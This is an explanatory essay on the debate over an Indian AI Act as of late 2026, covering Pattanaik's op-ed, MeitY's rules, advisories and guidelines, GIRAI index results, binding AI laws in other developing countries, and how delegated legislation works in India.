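# Proposals for the Design of an Indian AI Act, September 2026

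## The op-ed and India's turn towards an AI law

India has no Act of Parliament on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and public bodies that build or use AI there work under older statutes, ministry rules, guidance from sector regulators and non-binding national guidelines. Through 2025 the government defended this arrangement. In June and July 2026 the technology minister and his most senior civil servant both said that India may need a new law, and a debate began over what it should contain.

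Jeet Pattanaik joined that debate with *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), an op-ed of 30 September 2026 in the Review of Democracy, an online journal published at Central European University. Pattanaik argues that the content of an Indian AI Act matters more than its passage. In Pattanaik's view, the government has accepted the need for a law, at least in principle, and the open question is what kind of law it should be.

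### Pattanaik's argument

The op-ed opens in Telangana, a state in southern India, where a government computer system mistook a widow's late husband for a car owner and the family lost its subsidised rice. From that case Pattanaik builds an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems already harm people in India through decisions that no legal rule governs.
2. The measures India has taken on AI aim mostly at online platforms and private companies.
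3. Nearly all of those measures rest on executive rule-making, which means that a single ministry wrote them and Parliament never voted on them.
4. Parliament should therefore pass an AI Act.

On the first premise, Pattanaik stresses that no law obliged an official to look at the widow's case again, and that this gap would exist whichever party governed the state. Read strictly, the premise goes too far, because anyone in India can challenge a government decision in a High Court under the Constitution, whether a clerk or a computer produced it. On Pattanaik's account, the law lacks a duty on officials themselves that would have applied before the family lost its food and without the family having to sue.

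Pattanaik qualifies the second premise by calling the government's existing measures a decent start. The op-ed names four: the data protection Act of 2023, the February 2026 rule changes on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the Reserve Bank of India's framework for AI in finance, and the new IndiaAI Safety Institute, which gives the state technical expertise. Pattanaik describes the data protection Act as up and running, but Shivangi Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, says it takes full effect on 13 May 2027. This probably helps Pattanaik's argument, since it means India has less binding law in force than the op-ed suggests.

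The third premise rests on two complaints about the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the statute under which the ministry makes most of its rules for online services. The first is about the Act's age, and the minister agrees with it. The second, which Pattanaik thinks is more serious, is that a ministry can issue a rule quickly and withdraw it just as quickly.

The first two premises are about what the rules cover, and the third is about the form they take. If the trouble is that ministries can make and unmake the rules, any Act fixes it, whatever it contains. But a statute on deepfakes and chatbots would leave a family in Telangana no better protected against a faulty welfare database. A reader who accepts all three premises therefore has reason to want an Act, and more reason to care what is in it. A reader who accepts only the first two could instead ask for better rules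 on government use of AI, department by department.

Pattanaik also places India among the developing economies of the Global South, most of which have only soft law on AI, meaning principles and strategies that create no enforceable right. On this view, India's choice is an example of a wider problem, which is that governments find it easier to acquire AI than to build a legal framework to govern it.

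The summary at the head of the op-ed contains four claims about design:

- India should build on its public digital infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange. The best known are Aadhaar, a biometric identity number, and UPI, an instant payment network.
- It should borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, in which a system's legal duties grow with the harm that its use could cause.
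- It should learn from Europe's mistakes with that Act.
- It should hold the state to the same standard as business.

Only the last claim follows from the premises. The other three are choices about method, and someone could reject all three and still want an Act that binds government departments. The first and last claims are also in tension, because an Act enforced through public digital infrastructure would rely on the state, the party it most needs to check. Such infrastructure belongs to the state or depends on its backing, and the Telangana system was itself a tool for linking government databases.

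### The ministry and its instruments

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is mainly responsible for AI policy in India. Ashwini Vaishnaw is its minister, and S. Krishnan, the IT Secretary, is its highest-ranking civil servant. Much of the public record of the government's thinking consists of their remarks to reporters and business audiences.

The ministry can act on AI through four kinds of instrument, and much of the dispute over an AI Act concerns how they differ.

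| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act (statute) | Both houses of Parliament pass it and the President assents | Binding until Parliament changes it or a court strikes it down | None on AI; the IT Act, 2000, is the nearest |
| Rule (delegated legislation) | A ministry, using a power that an existing Act gives it | Binding, within the limits of that power | The February 2026 amendments on AI-generated content |
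| Advisory | A ministry, usually by letter to firms | Doubtful; it states what the ministry expects | The March 2024 demand that AI companies get permission before releasing "unreliable" models |
| Guideline | A ministry, often with an expert committee | None | The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 |

The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, show how the second kind works. Despite the word "guidelines" in their title, they place legally binding obligations on intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content, such as social media platforms and messaging services. In a written reply to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024), the government said it had notified the rules (officially published them so that they take effect) on 25 February 2021 after consulting the public. It amended them in October 2022 and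 April 2023.

In February 2026 the ministry amended the same rules to deal with AI. The amendments define "synthetically generated information" to cover AI-made or AI-altered content that looks or sounds real. The definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements, and educational or design work done in good faith. Platforms must remove such content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. Pattanaik regards these amendments as India's first binding rules specific to AI.

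The sanction for breaking the new rules comes from section 79 of their parent statute, the IT Act. It gives intermediaries a "safe harbour", which means they are not liable for what their users post so long as they meet certain conditions. According to Asianet Newsable's *India's technolegal AI regulation a global benchmark*, a platform that knowingly allows synthetic content in breach of the new rules risks losing that protection. A court could then hold it liable for the content. This gives a company with hundreds of millions of users a strong incentive to comply, but it gives none to a body that is not an intermediary, because that body has no safe harbour to lose.

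### What the IT Act covers

Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000 to give electronic records and signatures legal standing and to punish computer crime. Later amendments added offences such as identity theft, cheating by impersonation and the circulation of private images. *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), an article in the government magazine New India Samachar, lists the Act among the laws that already deal with harms from AI, and gives fraud, identity theft by deepfake and the misuse of private images as examples. In each example, a person uses AI to do something that was already illegal.

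Lawyers and the ministry disagree about whether that is enough, as do people within the ministry to some extent. SCC Online's *human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026), a legal critique from June, faults the November 2025 guidelines for giving little or no explanation of why India should keep to its current statutes. It argues that the IT Act and the data protection Act presuppose conventional software, which does what its programmers wrote. Present AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and their makers often cannot say in advance what a system will do, so there may be nobody who wrote a faulty instruction for the law to hold responsible.

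The government expressed its contrary view in Parliament during the session of 20 July to 13 August 2026. In an August column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Nadkarni reported that Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, had asked whether generative AI systems and chatbots count as intermediaries and so qualify for safe harbour. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, replied that the answer depends on the service and what the system does in it. He added that the IT Act is technology-neutral and applies to all computer resources, including AI.

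Prasada's point about neutrality is sound, but the first half of his reply shows that the Act can apply to AI without settling who owes what to whom. The Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of another person. A search engine fits that definition reasonably well, but a chatbot that composes a fresh answer is harder to place. A reply of "it depends" leaves the company and the injured user to find out in court whether it is an intermediary.

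Indian courts have meanwhile done a good deal with existing law. On 5 August, as Nadkarni reports, the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes that falsely tied a union minister and his family to alleged impropriety over an ethanol-blending programme. On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, holding at that early stage that the copyright statute's fair-dealing exception covered the storage of ANI's works for training. Those who think India can manage without a new Act can cite both cases. But the Bombay judges also asked why platforms had no effective process for dealing with plainly abusive material, so that victims had to go to court. A union minister can bring such a case far more easily than a family that has just lost its rice.

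### How the government changed its position

By the time of the guidelines, the government had been refusing to legislate on AI for several years, though it had wavered once. According to Business Standard, Vaishnaw told Parliament in writing in April 2023 that the government was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth. By 11 December 2024 he had softened his position. The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024) reports that he told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the government was "open to the idea" of a new law but that it would take a lot of consensus.

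What consensus there was at that time was against an AI law. In *India's AI Regulation Journey*, Shatakratu Sahu (2025) presented a working paper on stakeholders' views, written with Amlan Mohanty for the think tank Carnegie India. Sahu and Mohanty found broad agreement that India did not need an AI-specific statute and should instead strengthen existing law, encourage self-regulation and regulate particular problems where necessary.

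MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of early November 2025 took much the same approach. A few days later, the journalist Murali Krishnan (2025) summarised it in *India charts its own course on AI regulation* as the use of existing frameworks such as the IT Act and the data protection Act. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* points out that the guidelines relied on voluntary commitments but left room for mandatory duties later.

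IT Secretary Krishnan made the plainest case against a new statute when he spoke to an industry audience on 16 December 2025. The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* reports him saying that India already had many laws and that he was inclined to avoid a new one "unless you absolutely have to". He thought intellectual property law and the data protection Act together covered a fair number of the issues. He said the government wanted "under no circumstances" to get in the way of innovation, but warned that it would act if the technology caused harm.

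The government showed little sign of change over the next few months. Vaishnaw spoke in favour of "techno-legal" governance at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). The government uses this term for building legal requirements into technical systems as well as into law. The February amendments on synthetic content again extended the IT Act. In April the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a high-level body to coordinate the ministries, with a committee of experts to support it.

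On 9 June 2026, Vaishnaw gave an interview to the news agency PTI, which Rediff published the same day as *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). (Nadkarni's July column dates the interview to 11 June.) PTI asked whether India would consider a dedicated AI law or keep amending rules under the IT Act. Vaishnaw called the subject very complex and said the existing Act had achieved certain things, but that "there is a requirement for a new law" because the world of AI is so different from the world of 2000. He said that discussions with industry were under way and that the aim would be to balance innovation with the safety of citizens.

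Krishnan followed on Friday 3 July, at a cyber security event of the Confederation of Indian Industry. He said that the ministry had so far used the IT rules and other existing provisions, "but now probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Pattanaik quotes this remark from The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Krishnan sounds more tentative in the longer account in Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026), where he says that the conversation had "commenced" and the ministry would "start looking at it". Asked for a timetable, he said that officials could prepare a draft but he could not say when a law would come out.

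Six days later, on 9 July, he announced that the government would open discussions with stakeholders and begin drafting. He also said that ministries had submitted about 762 suggestions for where and how to use AI after India hosted the AI summit in February. Nadkarni notes that these suggestions concern adoption and have little to do with regulation. They are still relevant to Pattanaik's second premise, because they suggest how much more AI the Indian state intends to use while the law on AI is still aimed mainly at companies.

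Nadkarni wrote in July that the minister's statement seemed to contradict the government's earlier stance. Krishnan presented it as continuity, saying that he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right. His December remarks allow that reading, since "unless you absolutely have to" left room for regulation if it became necessary. Either way, someone in the ministry changed their mind within about six months about whether regulation was necessary. The reason Vaishnaw gave does not explain the timing, because the IT Act was already 25 years old in December.

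Krishnan offered a better explanation in an interview with the broadcaster NDTV Profit, reported on 19 July in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now regulating access to certain frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. India, he said, should respond with "a well-calibrated set of rules" that included guardrails for AI platforms but did not stifle innovation. Domestic events also pushed India towards regulation. In early June, the Reserve Bank had told banks and other firms it supervised to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from frontier AI by the end of the month.

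On 11 September the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, took up the subject in a speech at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. She spoke about finance and other critical sectors and did not announce a statute, but parts of the speech come close to Pattanaik's concerns. The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) quotes her as saying, "AI may assist judgement, but responsibility must remain human and institutional." She said that decisions made with AI need more review, explanation and appeal when their consequences are more serious, and that higher-risk uses should get closer scrutiny both before and after deployment. She wanted regulators, boards and senior managers to know where their institutions use AI, which decisions it influences, what data it depends on and what could happen if it fails. Syed (2026), in *Finance Minister Nirmala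 Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections*, covers the more alarmed part of the speech, in which she warned of cyberattacks, the manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections.

The widow in Telangana did not get a review, an explanation or an appeal. But Sitharaman's examples came from banks and technology companies, and over the summer Vaishnaw and Krishnan spoke almost entirely about deepfakes, fraud, frontier models and the duties of AI platforms. Pattanaik writes that the government seems to have reached the op-ed's conclusion in principle. That is true in that the government now wants a law, but it wants one because it is worried about what private companies and criminals do with AI. An Act drafted to address that worry could leave out public authorities without its drafters noticing.

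It was also not certain by 30 September that the result would be a separate Act. In July, Nadkarni raised the possibility that the government would fold AI into a general overhaul of the IT Act that had been in preparation for some time, and in August still described the form of the instrument, its scope and its relation to existing law as undecided. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised that a consultation paper, which might have settled some of this, would be published within a month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the paper was still delayed.

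## Non-binding guidelines and binding law in the Global South

The AI Governance Guidelines remain India's main national policy on AI until Parliament legislates. Pattanaik argues for an Act on the assumption that the Guidelines' lack of legal force matters to people harmed by AI systems, in India and across the Global South.

The difference between soft law and binding law is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose an automated system wrongly rejects a woman's application for a benefit. Under soft law, she can complain to the department, tell a journalist, or point out that officials have ignored the government's own principles. Officials may then correct the mistake, but they don't have to. Binding law gives her a legal claim that they must answer. Depending on the law's terms, she may be able to demand reasons, have a person reconsider the decision, appeal to a regulator, or sue for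 compensation.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) describes two laws from developing countries that work this way. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection proclamation allows people to contest a fully automated decision, give their view of it and ask for a human to intervene. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code allows people to object to automated decision-making and take the matter to a regulator or a court.

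Non-binding guidelines sometimes gain legal force, for example when a ministry writes one into its contracts with suppliers, or when a regulator uses one to decide what counts as reasonable care under an existing statute. Until that happens, a person harmed by an AI system has to rely on the responsible organisation's goodwill or its fear of embarrassment.

### India's AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released a first draft for public comment in January 2025 and in July appointed a committee to write the final text. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras chaired the committee. The other members included officials, a Microsoft researcher, a partner in the law firm Trilegal, a co-founder of the software-industry group iSPIRT, and Amlan Mohanty, whose working paper with Sahu had found little support for an AI statute. The government's published list of members includes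 nobody from a consumer, labour or civil-liberties organisation.

The principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to the government's announcement that day, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines* gives 4 November.) Some accounts date them to February 2026, probably because of the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer of 15 February which describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". The explainer covers the same seven principles, committee and action plan, so the government was presenting an existing document to a new audience.

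The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank committee published in August 2025. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists them as trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these would fit any country's AI strategy. Innovation over restraint is more specific, because under it officials should, other things being equal, prefer responsible innovation to caution when the two conflict.

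The committee concluded that a separate AI statute was "not needed given the current assessment of risks", reasoning that existing statutes already cover many of the harms. The data protection Act, for example, applies to a company that trains a model on personal data without consent.

The committee did find gaps. India restricts prenatal scans to prevent sex selection, and the committee asked for a review of that law because AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also recommended amending the IT Act to clarify the respective responsibilities of AI developers, deployers and users. It thought safe harbour immunity would probably not extend to many systems that generate or modify content. Prasada's answer to Parliament the following summer was less clear on this point.

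For much of the rest, the committee relied on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification, and it was frank that nobody can enforce them. It proposed rewards for companies that adopt them:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials with some legal immunity
- a government rating, certificate or endorsement
- technical help
- venture capital.

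Pressure on the others would come from published test results, from competitors and civil society groups that report violations, and from hearings before regulators and parliamentary bodies. The committee also proposed a national AI incident database, to which individuals could report harm, and complaint channels inside organisations that deploy AI. One of its lists of recommendations uses the word "mandate" for these channels, although non-binding guidelines cannot require them.

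An AI Governance Group would coordinate the ministries, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, while the AI Safety Institute would do research and testing. The government set up the group, under a slightly different name, in April 2026. Enforcement would stay with existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank in finance, and the committee that proposed the group did not list hearing complaints among the group's functions. That committee wrote its practical advice for industry and regulators, so the advice is not addressed to a state food department that runs its own AI system.

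The committee expected regulators to turn some voluntary measures into requirements as the industry matured, and the long-term part of its action plan includes drafting new laws for new risks. The February explainer acknowledged that the voluntary frameworks lacked legal force and that users often had no effective redress. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), Vaishnaw said on 23 October 2026 that the risks of AI now warranted a law. He in effect applied the committee's own test but reached a different conclusion.

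### What GIRAI measures and found

The committee thought that India's approach could benefit the Global South, and Sood said at the launch that the government's AI programme would inspire many countries there. Judging by the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), most of those countries already rely on non-binding policy, and it is not clear that this has helped them.

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, publishes GIRAI with funding mainly from Canadian and British public bodies. For the second edition, researchers covering 135 countries answered a survey of up to 382 questions, using public evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. They looked for "frameworks", meaning anything from statutes to strategy papers, on 17 policy topics such as children's rights, redress and public procurement. They also looked for signs that governments had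 acted on those frameworks.

Each country receives a score out of 100. In each of five areas, which the index calls dimensions, the score combines government policy (P), civil society engagement (C) and wider conditions such as the rule of law (E):

dimension score = 0.6P + 0.1C + 0.3E

The final score is the average of the five dimension scores, multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor depends on how many kinds of unacceptably risky AI the researchers found the government using, such as mass facial recognition or discriminatory systems in public services. The factor is 1 for none, 0.96 for one kind, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

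The main results differ sharply between developed and developing economies:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics with a framework, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Average number of topics with a framework, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of framework cases that are non-binding | 42% | 78% |
| Gains in enforceability between editions | 67 | 9 |
| Share of framework cases with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |
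| Average score | 55 | 27 |

A "case" here is one country's coverage of one topic, so a single broad law can produce a dozen cases, and the 78% is not a share of laws or countries. The figures imply that the average country in the South has binding rules on about one of the 17 topics, and the average country in the North on about six. Counting documents gives a similar picture of recent policy. Adams and colleagues give two totals for new frameworks, 150 non-binding out of 197 and 164 out of 215, but both come to 76%.

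The EU's AI Act explains much of the North's lead in new binding rules. It took effect for 21 of the countries in the index at once and accounted for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability. Of the remaining gains, 16 were in the North and nine in the South, though the index covers only 37 countries in the North and 98 in the South. The North therefore still leads without the Act, but few governments anywhere outside the EU have been turning AI principles into enforceable law. Adams and colleagues say that the EU's progress may hide how little there has been elsewhere.

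Across all countries, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, even though they counted any government activity that matched the framework. The most common activities were training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had run. These may be useful to the officials who attend, but they don't help someone get a decision overturned.

### India's entry and the "governance asymmetry"

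India ranks 46th of 135, with a score of 41.77. That is well above the average for the Global South and somewhat above the world average of about 35. Its results by dimension are uneven:

| Dimension | India | Average of all countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | 56.94 | 40.05 |
| Inclusion and diversity | 54.18 | 34.43 |
| Labour and skills | 40.55 | 37.57 |
| Ethics and sustainability | 39.60 | 35.07 |
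| AI use in public service | 33.30 | 31.36 |

India's lowest score is for the government's own use of AI, where it is barely above average. This fits Pattanaik's complaint that Indian measures mostly target platforms and companies.

India also lost marks because it is one of 35 countries where Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that the state had deployed AI systems with unacceptable risks. India's five dimension scores average 44.91, and its final score is 7% lower as a penalty for two kinds of system. Without the penalty, India would rank 41st. The researchers warn that such evidence is easier to find in countries with an active press and civil society, so countries without a penalty may still have deployed such systems.

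The survey covers India only up to 30 September 2025, five weeks before MeitY released the guidelines, so it does not cover several later measures with more legal weight. The most important are the February 2026 amendments on synthetic content. The Reserve Bank's instruction to assess cyber risks from frontier models followed in June 2026. The data protection Act still lacked its detailed rules when the guidelines came out.

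Soft law has also continued to spread. Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, describes the telecom regulator's draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecommunications. The regulator released them on 30 October 2026, months after the IT Secretary had called for legislation. The next edition of GIRAI will cover the two years to 30 September 2027 and will count the February amendments, as well as an Indian AI Act if Parliament passes one by then.

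Pattanaik takes the phrase "governance asymmetry" from Adams and colleagues, who use it to describe how developing countries adopt the language of responsible AI without the legal instruments to enforce it. Pattanaik writes that India "currently sits on the wrong side of it". This is right for the period the index covers because, by Pattanaik's own account, India's first binding rules specific to AI came later. By September 2026 it was only partly right. India had joined the countries with enforceable rules on deepfakes, but the legal position of people who depended on a government department's AI system had not changed.

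India scores higher than about two-thirds of the countries in the index, so the claim would be wrong if it meant that India was behind other developing countries in general. GIRAI also leaves out some legal remedies available to Indians, such as the right to challenge an official decision in a High Court, which predates AI and is not part of any AI framework. However, a country's general respect for the rule of law does affect its score.

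### Binding laws in other developing countries

Several governments in the Global South have made binding rules on AI, and they have gone about it in quite different ways. Adams and colleagues single out the following, among others:

| Instrument | Form | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM | Executive decree under a statute on AI | Human review of AI-based systems; a ban on manipulative AI; human rights assessments before high-risk uses |
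| Kyrgyz Republic, Digital Code (2025) | General code on digital matters | Right to object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or court; risk assessments for AI systems |
| Ethiopia, Proclamation 1321/2024 | Data protection law | Right to contest fully automated decisions; employers must tell staff about profiling |
| Colombia, Joint Directive 007 of 2025 | Directive from the Attorney General's and Ombudsman's offices | State bodies must publish what their algorithmic systems are for, what data they use and who developed them |
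| Uruguay, Law 20.396 (2025) | Labour law for digital platforms | Written explanation of automated decisions about working conditions; right to bargain collectively |

Peru's decree covers 13 of the index's 17 topics, more than any other adopted law in the Global South. Its high-risk uses include employment, education and access to essential services, so it probably applies to much of what public bodies do with AI. Colombia's directive is the only one of the five written specifically for the state. It requires greater openness for systems with a high impact on people, and provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation.

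Peru has a statute on AI, Law 31814, but its stated purpose is to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. The detailed obligations are in the decree that the executive made under that statute. The South's most comprehensive binding AI rules are therefore executive rules, which is awkward for Pattanaik, who distrusts this kind of instrument in India. But Peru's legislature had first passed a law about AI, whereas MeitY has had to use a statute from 2000.

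Three of the laws in the table are not AI laws. Ethiopia put its right to contest automated decisions in a data protection law, Uruguay put its protections in labour law, and the Kyrgyz Republic passed a law on digital matters as a whole. India could do something similar without an AI Act. Its data protection Act gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, but no general right to contest an automated decision. Parliament could add one. This reform would be narrower than the one Pattanaik wants, but it might be quicker, and it could help someone wrongly removed from a welfare list more than a long law on chatbots would.

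Binding law does not guarantee a high score. Peru, which has a binding AI law, ranks 34th in GIRAI with 50.06, while Brazil ranks 11th with 63.30. Most of the Brazilian measures that Adams and colleagues praise are strategies, plans and handbooks, but the government acted on them. For example, five agencies developed an online platform to help officials buy AI, and the labour ministry set up a working group on AI and employment. Brazil scores 67 on the use of AI in public service, and Peru scores 41. A government that wants to act can evidently do a good deal under soft law, but if it loses interest, nobody can compel it to follow its strategy.

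GIRAI's count of binding laws is already out of date for countries besides India. Kazakhstan and Vietnam adopted general AI statutes in the last two months of 2025, after the survey closed.

### Objections to binding law

A law may change little if the state cannot carry it out. In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, writes that weak implementation in developing countries reflects shortages of finance, infrastructure and technical skill, not simply a lack of ambition. MeitY's committee described similar limits in India, where officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to judge the AI systems they buy or supervise.

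India's data protection Act, for example, gave people no more protection in its first two years than a guideline would have. Parliament passed it in August 2023, and it was still not in force when the guidelines appeared more than two years later.

The GIRAI figures do not show that binding law fails, however, because most of the Southern frameworks behind the 45% implementation rate are non-binding. Governments may neglect these frameworks partly because nobody can enforce them. Some legal duties also need little technical capacity. An official can recheck a rejected claim for food rations with just the file and some time, but the law must specify who steps in if the official refuses. The objection is strong against an Act that lists duties without a starting date, a budget or anywhere to complain, but weaker against Pattanaik, who already argues in the op-ed that an Act's content matters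 more than its passage.

Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, offers a different explanation in another foreword to the index. Dhar argues that developing countries use soft law because they lack bargaining power, not imagination or legal skill, and cites Peru and Uruguay as proof that they can write good laws. They have to regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace, while the models, capital, infrastructure and technical standards are elsewhere. A government in that position may fear that strict rules will drive away investment or cut off access. If Dhar is right, India could write a good AI Act and still back down when a large foreign company objected to it.

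Lack of money only partly explains the preference for non-binding guidelines. Countries in the Middle East have frameworks on nearly half of the index's topics, and about 94% of that coverage is non-binding, a higher share than in Africa. Several of those governments are rich and invest heavily in AI, so lack of money is unlikely to be their reason for preferring soft law. Some of them may not want laws that courts and citizens could enforce against them.

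India also has more leverage than most developing countries, since few companies would give up hundreds of millions of users. More importantly, Dhar's argument concerns foreign technology companies, and a state government does not need their consent to give reasons for its own welfare decisions or to have an official review them. Dhar wants governments to make their own use of AI visible and accountable, which is close to Pattanaik's position.

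The government's defence of voluntary rules deserves more weight. MeitY's committee argued that AI changes too quickly for detailed legislation and that India does not yet have good evidence about which harms are common. Heavy regulation now would burden a young industry. Voluntary measures can change as the risks do, and regulators can learn from companies that adopt them what to make compulsory later. Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025), published two days after the guidelines' launch, similarly argued that how well they worked would show whether India needed an AI bill.

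That would have been a reasonable experiment, but the government did not wait for the result. Its action plan scheduled a working incident database for the medium term, and within seven months Vaishnaw was calling for a new law. The design also had weaknesses. Companies that volunteer for audits and publish their test results are likely to be the more careful ones, so their experience is poor evidence of how the rest behave. The proposed rewards would do little to influence government departments, which do not need venture capital and cannot lose claimants to a competitor.

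Flexibility also makes it harder for businesses to plan. Carnegie India (2024) found that since 2022 the government had swung between leaving AI alone and intervening directly, which had caused some confusion. A company planning a product several years ahead might prefer a moderately strict statute to a lenient policy that could change at any time.

The pace of the technology is still a serious difficulty in drafting a law. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models when the consultation paper failed to appear. Parliament would have trouble writing a lasting definition of a frontier model or rule on how to watermark synthetic video. Standards that experts can revise are a better tool for both. But a duty to tell people why they lost a benefit, and to let them appeal, does not depend on how the system works. It would have applied to the software that Telangana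 used and would apply equally to whatever replaces it.

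## An Act of Parliament and rules made by a ministry

Indian ministries already issue binding rules, called delegated or subordinate legislation, that they can revise without going back to Parliament. *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government*, a 2012 article from PRS Legislative Research, an independent group that studies Indian lawmaking, explains that Parliament usually delegates this power because some details need frequent adjustment and amending the Act each time would be impractical. Pattanaik complains that almost everything India has done about AI rests on executive rules of this kind.

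### How a rule becomes law

Indian Kanoon's *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* reproduces the provision under which MeitY makes its rules for online services. A rule goes through four stages:

1. Parliament grants the power. Section 87 lets the central government make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act" and lists forty matters they may cover, from fees for electronic signature certificates to the procedure for blocking websites.
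2. The ministry notifies the rule by publishing it in the Gazette, the government's official journal. Section 87 does not require a vote or a public consultation first, although MeitY often publishes a draft for comment.
3. The ministry lays the rule before both Houses for a total of thirty days while they are in session. If both Houses agree before the end of the following session, they can change or annul it. Anything done under the rule in the meantime remains valid.
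4. Anyone the rule affects can challenge it in court. Judges can strike it down for breaching the Constitution, as they can an Act, or for going beyond what the parent Act allows.

The last ground applied in a case about Delhi's airport, where the government approved a development fee for passengers in 2009. The Supreme Court struck down the approval because, as PRS Legislative Research explains, the Act allowed such a fee only if an independent regulator had set it.

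Parliament has only weak power at the third stage. Under the usual arrangement, which The Wire's *Delegated Legislation* calls "negative resolution", a rule stands unless Parliament acts against it. Under the rarer "affirmative resolution", Parliament has to vote for the rule. A ministry has to lay its rules before Parliament only if the parent Act requires it, and drafters have regularly included that requirement only since 1971.

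Under section 87, both Houses must also agree before Parliament can amend or annul a rule. An Indian government holds office because a majority in the Lok Sabha supports it, so Parliament cannot do either unless some of the government's own supporters oppose the rule. In 2012 PRS Legislative Research described the amendment or annulment of rules as "quite rare", though it gave no count, and said the committees that examine rules were under-resourced.

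One of these rare attempts prompted the article. P. Rajeeve, a member of the Rajya Sabha, had moved to annul the IT Act's 2011 rules for intermediaries, which required them to remove "grossly harmful" or "blasphemous" content within 36 hours of a complaint. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, had sent fake complaints and found that some companies took down harmless material. The rules stayed in force until MeitY itself replaced them in 2021.

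Unlike a rule, a bill does not become law if Parliament does nothing, so ministers have to find time for it, defend it in public and collect the votes. A majority that ignores a bad rule can also pass a bad bill after little debate, but the opposition can still criticise the text before anyone has to obey it.

### The March 2024 advisory

Pattanaik's example of how easily the ministry changes its mind begins with a two-page advisory on AI that MeitY sent to platforms on 1 March 2024. LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India* quotes the main passage, which allowed companies to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". Companies also had to label these models as fallible, and the ministry suggested a "consent popup" to warn users. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, links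 the advisory to the approaching national election and to an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot had given a journalist about the prime minister.

Start-ups objected that a permission requirement would hold back AI development in India. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW, a legal website. On 15 March the ministry replaced the first advisory with a new one. According to Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, the new version dropped the permission requirement, kept the labels, and allowed companies to warn users by pop-up or an equivalent method. It also covered content that was unlawful under any applicable law, where the first version had referred to the IT Rules. Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight* says that the ministry reportedly sent the new version to eight of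 the largest platforms, including WhatsApp, YouTube and ShareChat.

The episode is weaker evidence for Pattanaik's claim than it looks, because the ministry did not make or reverse a rule. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. Neither advisory had to be published in the Gazette or laid before Parliament. If MeitY had made the same demand in a formal rule, companies could have argued that it exceeded the Act, since section 87's long list does not mention approving software before its release.

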